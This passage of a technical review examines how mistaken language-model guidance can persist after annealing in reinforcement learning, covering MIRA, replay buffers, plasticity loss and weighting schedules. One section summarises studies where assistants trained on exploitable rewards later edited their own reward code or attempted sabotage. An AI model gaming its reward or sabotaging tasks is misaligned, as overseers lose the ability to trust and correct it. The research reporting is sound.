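Mei and colleagues also tried lowering the entropy bonus gradually, much as MIRA lowers ξ. They obtained only partial results and left the general case open, because their proof requires every action's probability to stay above a positive minimum, and the probabilities of the other actions approach zero as a policy converges to the best one. If gradual annealing is hard to analyse for an entropy bonus, whose effect is known exactly, a general guarantee for a language model's unknown mistakes is probably far from being proved.

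### When the agent learns from the actions it tries

A real agent doesn't know the average result of every action. It tries one, sees the reward and updates its policy, and its policy determines what it tries next. In this setting a temporary mistake can become permanent even with two actions.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent choosing between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The agent learned by natural policy gradient from one sampled action at a time. Before each update, it subtracted a baseline from the reward; in PPO, the critic provides this baseline. The baseline doesn't affect the average update, but it strongly affects individual ones. With a baseline of −1, even the action with reward 0 scores 0 − (−1) = 1, so whichever action the agent tries becomes more likely. The researchers call this committal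 behaviour.

Such an agent has a positive probability of choosing the wrong action forever. The share of runs that settled on the wrong action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22% across three step sizes, with 100 runs of 200 steps at each.

Chung and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the probability that the agent never tries the right action again, which can be used to estimate the effect of earlier guidance. With a baseline of −1 and a step size of 0.1, the bound is about 11% if the guidance leaves the right action with a probability of 17%, as at update 800 in the table above, and about 93% if it leaves the action with a probability of 0.7%. An agent that never tries the right action again is permanently biased, and this bias arises after the objective has become correct.

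Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any number of actions and to batches of any fixed size. They found that the ranking of methods reverses when agents have to learn from samples. With exact updates, natural policy gradient closes the gap to the best policy exponentially fast, while with ordinary policy gradient the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/t after t updates. With sampled updates, ordinary policy gradient still converges to the best action, but natural policy gradient can settle on any action. They also proved that, without outside information about which action is best, no method can both beat the 1/t rate and be certain to find the best action.

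This result is a reason for caution because PPO resembles the natural method, but it doesn't prove that PPO gets stuck. It applies to updates that use the raw reward, whereas PPO subtracts the critic's estimate of the policy's value. If the critic is accurate, trying the wrong action yields a negative advantage whenever the right one has any probability, which makes the wrong action less likely. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the policy's value can ensure that the natural method converges to the best policy.

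Experiments by Chung and colleagues support the same conclusion. They started agents with a policy that gave the best of three actions a probability of only 0.6%. With a low baseline, some of the 15 runs ended on the second-best action, but all of them reached the best one when the baseline was the policy's true value, though sometimes slowly.

However, a critic that underestimates the policy's value would act like the low baseline. MIRA's utility may have a similar effect while it lasts, because it is never negative and the formula doesn't subtract its average. Each time the agent tries an action that matches a stored route, the utility pushes up the probability of that action. PPO implementations that shift each batch's advantages to average zero would offset some of this effect.

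Recent results are more encouraging for the ordinary policy gradient. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, when the agent repeatedly faces the same choice and no two actions have the same expected reward, the sampled version converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. Earlier proofs needed very small rates, below 0.00007 in one of the paper's examples.

The key step is to show that the agent can't pick the same action forever. Even if it picked the wrong action every time, its probability of picking another would fall no faster than 1/t, because the updates shrink as the agent becomes more certain. Added up over time, these probabilities grow without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so the agent eventually tries another action.

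*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves a similar result for a continuous-time version of the algorithm, for every finite starting point. So in that model, guidance that ends after a finite time cannot change the final policy, however wrong it was.

*Small steps no more* also shows that an agent can need more than a million updates to find the best action. In its simulations, agents chose among four actions for a million updates, with ten runs at each learning rate. At rates of 1 and 10, every run found the best action quickly. At 100, one run was still stuck near a worse action at the end, and at 1,000, three were. According to the theorem, these runs would all have recovered eventually.

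*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) explains one way this happens. Suppose two actions are nearly equal and many others are much worse. As the agent abandons the bad actions, it takes both good ones more often, but random differences between their probabilities grow. Unless the learning rate is about as small as the square of the gap between their expected rewards, the agent in effect picks one of the two at random. By the time it has abandoned the bad actions, it takes the one it picked almost every time. If that is the worse of the two, the agent then faces a two-action problem from a very bad starting point and can keep losing reward for a very long time.

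A slight push from a language model could plausibly decide this early race, although Lattimore's analysis includes no guidance. A follow-up, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), proves good performance for the ordinary step-by-step algorithm, but again only at learning rates that shrink with the square of the smallest gap. A wasted step in DoorKey gives a gap of 0.017, and its square is about 0.0003.

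None of these theorems covers PPO with a neural network on a task with many steps. Bahrpeyma's list of unresolved questions includes how the speed at which a shaping signal changes relates to the learner's stability.

### Conditions for recovery

For a policy with a separate preference for each action in each state, an agent can be expected to recover from mistaken guidance under these conditions:

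- Every channel of guidance ends, including any penalty on discouraged actions that the schedule for ξ does not control. For a particular mistake, the correction begins once ξU is smaller than the true loss Δ.
- Enough learning remains afterwards. With a constant learning rate, the agent needs roughly the sum of all the ξU terms divided by Δ, counted in updates from the start of training, just to get back to where it began. With a falling rate, it needs more.
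- The right action keeps a large enough probability for the agent to try it many times in the remaining training. An entropy bonus or a floor under the probabilities helps.
- Trying a wrong action makes it less likely. This requires a critic that does not badly underestimate the current policy, and learning rates small enough that a few lucky or unlucky samples can't settle the matter.
- The right action is better by a clear margin. Near-ties take longest to sort out, though they also cost the least reward at each choice.
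- The agent keeps visiting the states in which the guidance was wrong, and it acts well enough afterwards for the right action to show its value.

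## What can make the mistake last after the signal is gone?

These conditions describe an agent that has a separate preference for each action in each state and learns only from its latest experience. Most agents instead use a neural network, in which one parameter affects many states, and many also train repeatedly on stored experience. Either can preserve a mistake after the guidance ends. A mistake can also last because the agent never again takes the action that would correct it.

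### The agent stops opening the door

Take the agent that a wrong warning has taught to toggle only one time in 10,000. If it gets one chance to open the door in each episode, the probability that it never does so in 5,000 episodes is

0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

More time at the door would help. With ten chances per episode, the probability of never toggling falls below 1%.

Opening the door earns no reward by itself, though. Suppose the agent then needs three more actions in the right order. It has never been beyond the door, so it picks each correct action with probability one in seven, as an untrained policy would. With one chance per episode, it reaches the goal about once in 3.4 million episodes. The probability of no success in 5,000 episodes is 99.85%, and an even chance of at least one success takes about 2.4 million episodes. Until the first success, every return is 0, so opening the door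 and then running out of time does not reinforce toggling.

One success doesn't settle the matter either. PPO discards each batch after a few passes over it (four in MIRA), and clipping removes the incentive to raise an action's probability by more than about 20% per batch. After one success, the next therefore comes about 1.2 times as fast, the one after that 1.44 times as fast, and so on. If the first success takes T episodes, the waits add up to

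T × (1 + 1/1.2 + 1/1.2² + …) = 6T.

This is probably pessimistic. Once the critic has trained on experience that reaches the goal, it gives nearby states a higher value, so the agent gets credit for partial progress.

The usual protection is an entropy bonus, which Nourzad and Joe-Wong used with a coefficient of 0.01. When every return is 0 and the critic predicts 0, the bonus is the only systematic part of the update, and it pushes all actions towards equal probability. But this push is very weak for rare actions. With a separate preference for each of seven actions, the agent would need about 130,000 exact gradient steps of size 1 to raise an action's probability from 0.01% to 1%. Many PPO programs use an optimiser that enlarges small gradients, which could considerably reduce the number of steps.

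An entropy bonus of this size also gives little protection while the guidance is active. For a single choice, the best policy for the combined signal prefers one action over another by odds of e^(d/τ), where d is the difference in their shaped advantages and τ is the entropy coefficient. The early push in the useless-toggle example was 0.18. With enough training at that guidance weight, a push of that size towards a competing action gives odds of e¹⁸, or about 66 million to one, at τ = 0.01, but only about 37 to one at τ = 0.05. A designer could use the larger bonus while the guidance is active and reduce it afterwards.

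Forcing the agent to take some random actions sets a firmer lower limit on each action's probability. If the agent acts at random 5% of the time, each of seven actions has a probability of at least 0.7%, and the agent toggles about 36 times in 5,000 chances. But reaching the goal takes three further steps after the toggle, so the probability that none of those attempts succeeds is still about 90%.

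To teach the sequence, a designer can start some episodes beyond the door if the simulator allows it. The agent then learns the last part of the task first, so opening the door leads to states it already values. A bonus for unfamiliar states could also encourage the agent to go through the door, but it can distort the objective, as it did on the 5×5 DoorKey grid.

An agent can in principle make up for missing experience, though slowly, as long as the probability of the right action doesn't fall towards zero too quickly. The problem becomes permanent if that probability is exactly zero, for example if the agent always picks the action with the highest estimated value and never explores. In a training run of ordinary length, slow recovery may look the same as no recovery.

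### Old rewards in storage

Unlike PPO, many agents keep a replay buffer of past steps, which they sample repeatedly. One example is soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for simulated robots. If the buffer stores the combined reward r + w · f as a single number, lowering w changes only the rewards of new steps.

The table shows the average weight in the buffer when w falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the first million steps.

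| Steps so far | Current w | Average w if the buffer keeps the last million steps | Average w if it keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 million | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 million | 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 2 million | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 million | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

When annealing ends, the agent is still training on guidance at half strength. In the earlier example of a loop with a false bonus, the weight had to drop below about 0.24 before a goal 50 steps away became worth more than the loop. With a buffer that keeps everything, the average weight falls that low only after more than two million steps.

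The average weight may never fall for an action that the agent has stopped trying. If the agent tried the action only during the first 100,000 steps, the average weight in the stored rewards stays at 0.95 however long training continues. This matters most when the mistake was a penalty, because the agent then avoids the action and doesn't record its correct reward. A false bonus is more likely to be corrected, since it leads the agent to keep trying the action.

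The designer can fix this problem by storing r and f separately and multiplying f by the current weight each time the agent samples a step. This requires no further requests to the language model. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method that learns its reward from human feedback, similarly recalculates the rewards of all past experience whenever its reward model changes. This made learning more stable and brought large gains. Bahrpeyma suggests emptying or reweighting the buffer instead, which uses less of the data, but found no controlled study that compares the options.

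Some newer methods also store advantages. In *Policy as Data* (2026), the policy learns from a history of advantage estimates. A longer history makes the estimates steadier but can bias them towards older policies. If MIRA's guidance were added to such a history, the designer would have to keep A and U separate for the same reason.

A critic trained on the old rewards also keeps predicting them for a while after they end. How long depends on its training targets. Suppose its predictions are off by the same amount in every state the agent visits, and each update moves them a tenth of the way to their targets. If the target is one step of reward plus the critic's own prediction for the next state, discounted by γ = 0.99, it contains 99% of the error, and the error takes about 690 updates to halve. If the target is the full observed return, it contains none of the error, and the error takes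 about seven updates to halve.

Many PPO programs use a mixture of the two, controlled by a number λ. The share of the error that remains in the target is then

γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ).

Nourzad and Joe-Wong used λ = 0.95 on most tasks. At that value, the share is 83% and the error halves after about 41 updates, so a stale critic is usually a temporary problem.

It can still do damage in the meantime, especially if the mistaken signal was a penalty. Imagine that a language model wrongly takes away 0.02 at every step of a long episode, so the critic expects a return of about −2. If the penalty stops suddenly, each step turns out 0.02 better than predicted. The advantage estimate adds up these surprises to

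0.02/(1 − γλ) ≈ 0.34

for whatever action the agent took. That is 20 times the cost of a wasted step in DoorKey, and it reinforces the agent's current habits, good or bad. A false bonus has the opposite effect, because the agent's usual actions then look disappointing. Gradual annealing keeps the effect small, as it does with a potential, and programs that shift each batch's advantages to average zero remove most of it.

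MIRA avoids this problem because its guidance never enters the critic's targets. Its memory graph can outlast the schedule, but a wrong route in the graph has no effect on the agent once ξ is zero. Only the penalty on discouraged actions, which is not scheduled, remains. However, Nourzad and Joe-Wong point out that other agents can reuse the graph on the same task, and a new agent would start with ξ at full strength.

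Stored traces are the easiest cause to remove, because the designer knows where they are. They become permanent only if nobody removes them and the agent never collects the experience that would outweigh them.

### A network marked by its early training

A neural network may retain the effects of a wrong training signal, whereas later training can completely overwrite a wrong entry in a table. The network's inner layers learn features, which are the aspects of the input that later layers use to compute the output. If the early signal is wrong, the network may keep features that suited that signal and build on them later.

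Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with image classification, so that an agent's changing behaviour couldn't affect the result. They trained a network for 2,500 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They began with altered training data and steadily returned it to normal over the first 1,000 passes, then used the full, correct data for the last 1,500.

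| Alteration during the first 1,000 passes | Final error on training images | Final error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, drawn again at each pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stay the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Small part of the data at first, more added later | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The row with consistently wrong labels is the closest match to annealed guidance from a language model that makes the same mistakes every time. The network eventually classified nearly all the training images correctly, but it made about 30% more errors on new images than a network that hadn't started on wrong labels. Accuracy on new images had levelled off by the end of training, so more training of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

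A second experiment by Igl and colleagues suggests a reason. They first trained networks with a fixed share of correct data, then switched to the full data. To measure how useful the early features were, they froze those features and trained only a new final layer. Features that allowed about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, while features that allowed about 60% led to a marked drop in the final result. Their explanation is that a network replaces useless features but reuses ones that are partly right. Plans from a language model are often partly right, so this finding is worrying, although nobody seems to have repeated the test with such plans.

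Igl and colleagues reversed the damage by training a fresh network to copy the damaged network's answers on the training images, without the true labels. The fresh network classified new images as accurately as a normally trained one. Their method for agents, ITER, repeatedly copies the current policy and critic into fresh networks in the same way. It improved PPO on Multiroom, a MiniGrid task with up to four rooms, and on a set of video games with unfamiliar levels.

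In reinforcement learning, damage can also last because a damaged agent collects worse data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a SAC agent to make a four-legged robot run. After 100 steps of experience, they updated the agent 100,000 times on those steps alone, then trained it normally. It had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

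In a less extreme experiment, an agent updated nine times per step performed poorly. A fresh agent that started with the poor agent's stored experience learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The first agent therefore had the data it needed but couldn't learn from it, whereas an agent that never opens the door doesn't collect that data in the first place.

Nikishin and colleagues proposed periodically resetting some or all of the network while keeping the replay buffer. On simulated control tasks, resets raised the typical score of SAC from 501 to 656 and that of DrQ, which learns from images, from 569 to 762. On 26 Atari games, they raised the score of a third method, SPR, from 0.380 to 0.478. Emptying the buffer as well made performance much worse.

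Researchers have since questioned what caused these failures. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) distinguish loss of plasticity, the network's ability to fit new data, from runaway value estimates, which Hussing and colleagues proposed in 2024 as the true cause of the primacy bias. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents on three simulated robots and added noise to the agents' observations or actions.

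On the four-legged robot with the strongest observation noise, plain SAC's value estimates grew out of control and training never recovered. On a humanoid robot, the estimates stayed stable and the methods performed more alike. The researchers conclude that runaway estimates are the more catastrophic fault, while overfitting to early samples tends to cause gradual losses. They also found that plasticity fell most at the start of training, when language-model guidance usually has the most weight.

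Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with observation noise, but they don't fully solve the problem. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) found signs of primacy bias even in agents with resets, and warns that frequent resets can make it worse because the agent then trains more heavily on old data. Its proposed method gradually reduces the influence of old steps in the buffer, which would also reduce the influence of old shaping rewards. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown.

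The closest comparison for an agent that first imitates a language model's plans is an agent that first learns from stored data. In *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) built a simple task with two reward peaks and gave their agent stored data from around the lower peak only. When the agent could later explore, it stayed near that peak. Even with expert data added, it improved only slowly, so missing experience was probably not the whole problem.

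They then varied the length of the first stage on a maze task, from 250,000 to two million updates, with 20 seeds. All the agents scored about equally well at the end of that stage. Those with longer first stages improved less afterwards, and those with one or two million updates hardly improved at all. They also had fewer active units in their networks, a common sign of lost plasticity, although this correlation doesn't prove that the inactive units were the cause. The practical lesson for guidance is to stop imitating the language model once imitation no longer improves the agent's score.

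Huang and colleagues' remedy, REFIT, copies the trained policy into a fresh network and temporarily freezes a random part of that network, leaving it untrained. REFIT raised the final scores of two standard methods, summed over 16 tasks, by 35% and 20%. It made results worse on a few tasks, including a running task where one method's score fell from 65 to 51.

REFIT and ITER copy the agent's behaviour, including any wrong habit learned from mistaken guidance, and only make that behaviour easier for later training to change. A full reset erases the habit, but the agent learns it again if the buffer still contains the old shaping rewards, so a designer should correct those rewards before the reset. Copying suits PPO better because a full reset would erase everything the agent has learned, and PPO has no buffer to relearn from.

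It is unknown whether this kind of damage is permanent. It lasted through 1,500 clean passes in one study and almost a million steps in another, but training conditions in both were harsher than those for MIRA or most guided agents. None of these experiments used guidance from a language model, and most of the evidence from agents comes from methods that reuse their data much more than PPO does.

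### Habits that cost nothing in training

All the corrections so far depend on the mistake lowering the true return. If two actions bring the same true return, neither has an advantage over the other, and the expected update leaves the agent's preference where the guidance put it. The recovery time for two actions was the total push divided by the true loss Δ, so it is infinite when Δ is zero.

DoorKey penalizes most bad habits, because every wasted step lowers the reward. A mistake that wastes no steps could last, however. In Distracted DoorKey, a version that Nourzad and Joe-Wong built for their experiments, the key and the door are both yellow, and the room also contains a purple ball and a blue box. Suppose that guidance teaches an agent to fetch the yellow object that isn't the door. In training this is always the key, so the agent earns as much as one that has learned to fetch keys.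 The difference would appear only if the objects' colors changed, for example in a room with a blue key and a yellow ball. An unguided agent might learn the same shortcut, so a fair test would compare guided and unguided agents.

An entropy bonus can gradually weaken some of these habits. If the agent chooses one of two equally good actions 99% of the time, a bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 reduces that to 75% after about 1,500 exact gradient steps of size 1 in that state. Random noise in the updates may also shift the preference in either direction. But neither directly affects what the agent does in a room that never occurs in training. Its behaviour there changes only as a side effect of what it learns elsewhere.

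The image experiments by Igl and colleagues come closest to showing this kind of hidden damage, because the bad start barely affected the error on training images. In Climber, one of the video games they tested, copying the agent into fresh networks improved its play on new levels but not on its training levels.

MIRA reached the goal about 95% of the time in DoorKey layouts that were not part of its training. It is therefore unlikely to have learned a strong habit tied to particular layouts, but new layouts of the same task don't test for habits tied to colour or another feature that never varies.

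Language models provide more direct examples of behaviour that outlasts a corrected reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained assistants on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, starting with simple flattery. A small share of the time, the assistants then altered the code that computed their own reward, which they had never been trained to do. Retraining them not to exploit the early tasks made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

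In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and also began to behave badly in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts then corrected the bad behaviour mainly in tests that resembled chat, and it persisted in tasks where the model acted as an agent.

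These studies apply only partly to annealed shaping. They show that a habit can survive a corrected reward where the new training doesn't test it, and the same reasoning applies to a small agent in a grid world. But a language model has already learned a wide range of behaviour from its training text, so a lesson about one task can affect very different ones. A DoorKey agent starts without that range, so its mistakes should spread less. Neither study gradually lowered the weight of a flawed signal while keeping a correct reward in place, so they don't show how often annealing would leave such habits behind.

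A habit that makes no difference to the true reward can therefore be permanent, even with perfect annealing and unlimited training. A designer can remedy this by varying colours, objects and rules during training so that the habit sometimes lowers the true reward. Where that isn't practical, the designer can at least test for the habit. Bahrpeyma recommends testing shaped agents on states they have not seen and training some of them with deliberately wrong signals. In Distracted DoorKey, that could mean teaching one agent to fetch yellow objects, annealing the guidance to zero and then changing the colour of the key.

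## What do experiments show about when and how fast to lower the weight?

Changing the key's colour works as a test because the designer taught the wrong rule on purpose and knows what to look for. Experiments on annealing usually start from guidance that the researchers hoped was right and measure how fast and how well the agent learns, so we learn more from them about schedules than about recovery from a mistake.

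### MIRA against an unguided agent

MIRA's best evidence of recovery comes from Frozen Lake, where Nourzad and Joe-Wong used an 8×8 map and four random seeds. One agent started with routes that o4-mini had planned in three requests, without information about the slippery ice. Another started with no routes and queried the model during training. Both did better than plain PPO early on, but all three ended with about the same return. The guidance weight was 0.9, the highest on any task, so heavily weighted and partly wrong advice seems to have done no lasting harm.

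Recovery was easy here, though. Nourzad and Joe-Wong included Frozen Lake because PPO reliably solves it without help. The agent also slips on the ice, so it keeps visiting squares next to the advised route regardless of the guidance, whereas nothing pushes an agent towards a door it has learned to avoid.

On DoorKey, PPO alone ended with a return of 0.009. MIRA reached 0.295 with only the routes stored before training. Ten further requests to the language model during training raised this to 0.902, and twenty to 0.910. All the MIRA agents started from the same stored routes, so the requests during training account for the difference among them.

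The agent with a return of 0.295 may have needed more time, or its guidance may have faded too soon. If ξ gets close to zero before the agent reaches the goal reliably, the agent goes back to learning from sparse reward. It may also have learned a wasteful route. Nourzad and Joe-Wong list its return as 0.233 when its success rate first passed 90%, which would mean that it usually reached the goal but used about 80% of the 300 steps allowed. However, they also list a figure in that column for PPO, even though PPO succeeded only about 2% of the time, so it's unclear how literally to take the 0.233.

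Another set of runs helps determine when to start lowering the guidance weight, ξ. Nourzad and Joe-Wong varied ξ and η, the weight on the ordinary advantage. Changing η began to affect the return at iteration 131 without guidance, and between iterations 81 and 113 with guidance, depending on ξ. Before that point, the critic's estimates contribute almost nothing, so lowering ξ much earlier would remove the guidance while the agent has little else to learn from. Finding this point takes several parallel runs, so it is more useful for planning a schedule than for adjusting one during training.

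None of these runs compares a constant weight with an annealed one under guidance known to be wrong. The published settings give a value of ξ for each task, from 0.15 to 0.9, but no decay rate or final value. They therefore don't show whether ξ had reached zero when training stopped, and MIRA's theorem applies only in the limit as ξ goes to zero.

### Poor advice, late and early

Nourzad and Joe-Wong tested less reliable advice late in training on Distracted DoorKey. For the final phase, they replaced o4-mini with Gemini Pro and stopped screening the answers. The agent's performance stayed stable, but it converged more slowly and ended with a slightly lower return.

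By then the agent had a good policy and ξ was presumably small, so bad new routes could hardly affect it. This tests whether late mistakes can damage a trained agent, not whether an agent can recover from early ones. The slight loss may have come from Gemini's mistaken advice against toggling, since the penalty on discouraged actions is not lowered during training.

Other systems do schedule their penalties. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents to search for information. It strengthens the negative advantage of actions cited as important in several failed attempts but in no successful one. It lowers this extra penalty over training so that the agent can explore more freely later.

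Two further MIRA experiments seem to give conflicting evidence about early mistakes. In one, Nourzad and Joe-Wong trained three agents on DoorKey, accepting a suggestion if two, three or all four of the model's replies agreed. Lenient screening let in more doubtful routes and slowed improvement, but all three agents ended with similar performance, as we would expect if agents unlearn their errors.

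The other experiment compared agents trained from the start with plans from different language models, and their final returns differed. Plans from Gemini Pro and o4-mini both led to fast early learning, but o4-mini's included detours that proved useful later. Nourzad and Joe-Wong conclude that a model's reasoning affects the agent's "long-term policy quality". At least within the length of their runs, this is hard to reconcile with their claim that annealing lets the agent unlearn errors.

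The two results may differ because the mistakes are of different kinds. Screening removes occasional errors, and the agent can also replace them with better routes it finds itself. A consistent mistake, such as Gemma 3's needless door checks, appears in all of the model's plans, so the guidance rewards it repeatedly.

The two-action model of recovery gives a rough idea of how long such a habit could last. If ξ falls evenly from ξ₀ to zero over K updates, the agent needs about

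Kξ₀U/(2Δ)

updates, counted from the start of training, to get back to where it began. With a limit of 300 steps, one wasted step costs about 0.012. At ξ₀ = 0.25 and U = 0.72, the agent needs 7.5K updates. Annealing would have to finish within the first 13% of training for the agent merely to break even by the end.

The model swap doesn't prove a permanent bias, however. The runs may have been too short, or ξ may still have been above zero. Gemma's plans may have done no harm and just helped less than o4-mini's. Ruling out that last possibility would require comparison with an unguided agent that can solve the task, but plain PPO hardly ever solves even ordinary DoorKey in these experiments.

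### When should a teacher stop?

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared schedules more directly in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*. They trained a small language model (the student) to solve mathematics problems with help from a larger one (the teacher). The student writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step the teacher picks the token it would write next, given the student's text so far. The objective combines the reward for correct answers with w times the log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's tokens.

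This is only analogous to reward shaping, because the guidance is not part of the reward or the advantage. The reward part of the update changes the probability of the token the student wrote, but the teacher often gives a different token a higher probability. Liu and colleagues therefore rejected shaping for this purpose and raised the probability of the teacher's token directly. MIRA's utility, by contrast, can only reinforce actions the agent has tried.

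A constant weight still biases the objective if the teacher is wrong. Suppose that the right token is worth Δ more than the one the teacher recommends. If p is the probability of the right token, the student maximises

pΔ + w ln(1 − p),

and the best policy gives the teacher's wrong token a probability of w/Δ, or always chooses it if w is larger than Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and w = 0.002, that is 2%. Over ten such choices in one solution, the student would make at least one mistake about 18% of the time.

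Liu and colleagues compared four schedules over 300 training steps. The total in the table is the sum of the weights over all steps.

| Schedule | Starting weight | Weight reaches zero | Total guidance | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.002 | never | 0.6 | Competitive at first, then levelled off early |
| Strong start | 0.02 | step 200 | 2.0 | Low early in training |
| Decay to the last step | 0.002 | step 300 | 0.3 | Lower than with an end at step 200 |
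| Decay to step 200 | 0.002 | step 200 | 0.2 | Highest at the end |

The schedule with the strong start and the best schedule both ended at step 200, so the difference between them comes from the size of the weight. Too much guidance early on seems to have kept the student from exploring. The comparison with decay to the last step suggests that a final phase of training on reward alone helps. But the best schedule also applied the least guidance overall. A run with a constant weight of about 0.0007, which would supply roughly the same total, would show whether the timing matters or only the amount.

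Annealing had a modest effect on test scores. On mathematics benchmarks, the student averaged 45.6% with annealing, 44.1% with a constant weight and 43.4% in a comparison method without a teacher. On three tests outside mathematics, the averages were 56.8%, 56.0% and 52.1%, so most of that improvement came from having a teacher rather than from annealing. Liu and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

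The teacher was also good, averaging 68.6% in mathematics against the student's 19.0% before training. But it scored only 46.0% when limited to 8,192 tokens per answer, so by the end the student may have had little left to gain from imitating it. Even good guidance can hold an agent back once the agent has caught up, so a designer can't conclude from a plateau under a constant weight that the guidance was mistaken.

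### Hints that the agent will not have later

A constant weight did more damage in an experiment with hints. In *Teach to Learn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed a problem similar to sparse reward in DoorKey. They trained a language model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each question eight times, and GRPO computes each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

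In that case, the system shows the model a reference solution and prompts it to write four hints. The model then attempts the question eight more times with each hint, and some of these attempts usually succeed. The system multiplies the advantages of the hinted attempts by a weight between 0 and 1. The model gets no hints in the final tests.

The table shows average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, which scored 38.0% before training.

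| Weight on hinted attempts | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|
| No hinted attempts (plain GRPO) | 47.6% |
| Fixed | 45.0% |
| Linear decay | 48.3% |
| Exponential decay in stages | 51.3% |
| Falls as unaided attempts start to succeed | 53.8% |

With a fixed weight, the model did worse than one trained without hints. The hints came from correct solutions, so false information wasn't the cause. But solving a problem with a hint is a different task from solving it without one, and Wang, Li and colleagues found that the training updates for the two were often nearly at right angles. Hinted attempts kept producing large advantages throughout training, so much of the learning went into solving problems with hints, which the tests don't measure. The researchers selected each run's best checkpoint by its accuracy without hints, so a late decline can't fully explain the low score.

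The schedule for lowering the weight mattered almost as much as lowering it at all. Linear decay gained less than a point over plain GRPO, while the best method gained more than six points. Annealing also allowed more guidance. In an earlier comparison, using several hints per question sped up progress at first, but accuracy then fell. With the adaptive weight, runs with two or four hints reached about 51% by step 220, while a run with one hint was still near 44%.

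The adaptive weight depends on p, the share of all-failed questions among those the model has not fully mastered. In simplified form, the weight is proportional to p^5. It falls to 59% of its maximum when p is 0.9 and to 3% when p is 0.5, so the hints lose most of their influence as soon as unaided attempts begin to give a useful signal. Wang, Li and colleagues tried three exponents. A faster decline discarded useful early feedback, and a slower one let the hinted attempts dominate for too long.

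### Weights that respond to success

A weight that falls as the agent succeeds has a weakness when the guidance is wrong, because the guidance makes the agent fail and those failures keep the weight high.

*LAGEA* has this weakness in principle. Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, trained simulated robot arms with soft actor-critic. After each episode, a vision-language model looks at selected frames and writes a short diagnosis of what went wrong. Their system turns this and a measure of closeness to the goal into a shaping reward between −1 and 1. Its weight is

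ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P),

where P is an estimate of progress from 0 to 1. ρ_min is above zero, so the guidance never ends completely, although it applies only to steps on which the task reward is negative.

P is either the recent success rate or the square of the share of steps that bring the robot closer to the goal by the system's own measure, whichever is larger. A robot that never succeeds and moves closer on half its steps has P = 0.25, so its weight stays three-quarters of the way up the range. If the measure is wrong, a robot could move closer by that measure on 90% of its steps without ever completing the task. P would then be 0.81, and the weight would fall.

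The size of the rewards gives some protection against mistaken guidance. The task reward is −1 on a failing step and 1 on a successful one, and ρ is always below 1, so a failing step has a negative total even with the largest possible bonus. A mistaken bonus therefore can't make it worthwhile to put off success forever, but the guidance can still lead the robot to explore the wrong places.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive weights on six tasks with three seeds each. The average success rate was 80.0% with a fixed weight and 98.9% with an adaptive one. All of the difference came from two tasks. In one of them, pushing a puck, two of the three fixed-weight runs succeeded completely and the third failed completely. The evidence for the adaptive weight therefore depends on very few runs.

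As with MIRA, the choice of model affected the final result. On five tasks, average success was 80% with the usual vision-language model and between 56% and 68% with three others. With the weakest model, SmolVLM2, robots opened a door 57% of the time, compared with 78% for robots without guidance in a separate set of runs. The spread in both cases was close to 40 percentage points, so it's unclear whether the guidance did harm. Because the weight never reaches zero, the comparison also can't show whether any harm came from bias still in the objective or from the lasting effects of earlier guidance.

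The hint method has a similar weakness, because p would stay high if misleading hints kept unaided attempts from succeeding. Neither method estimates how well the agent would perform without the guidance.

### Letting the agent choose whether to take advice

Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, make that comparison. PIES requires fixing a schedule before the quality of the advice is known, and they wanted to avoid this. In their version, the agent decides at the start of each episode whether to follow the advice or the policy it has learned from the true reward, and it records the true return at the end. This is a two-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs.

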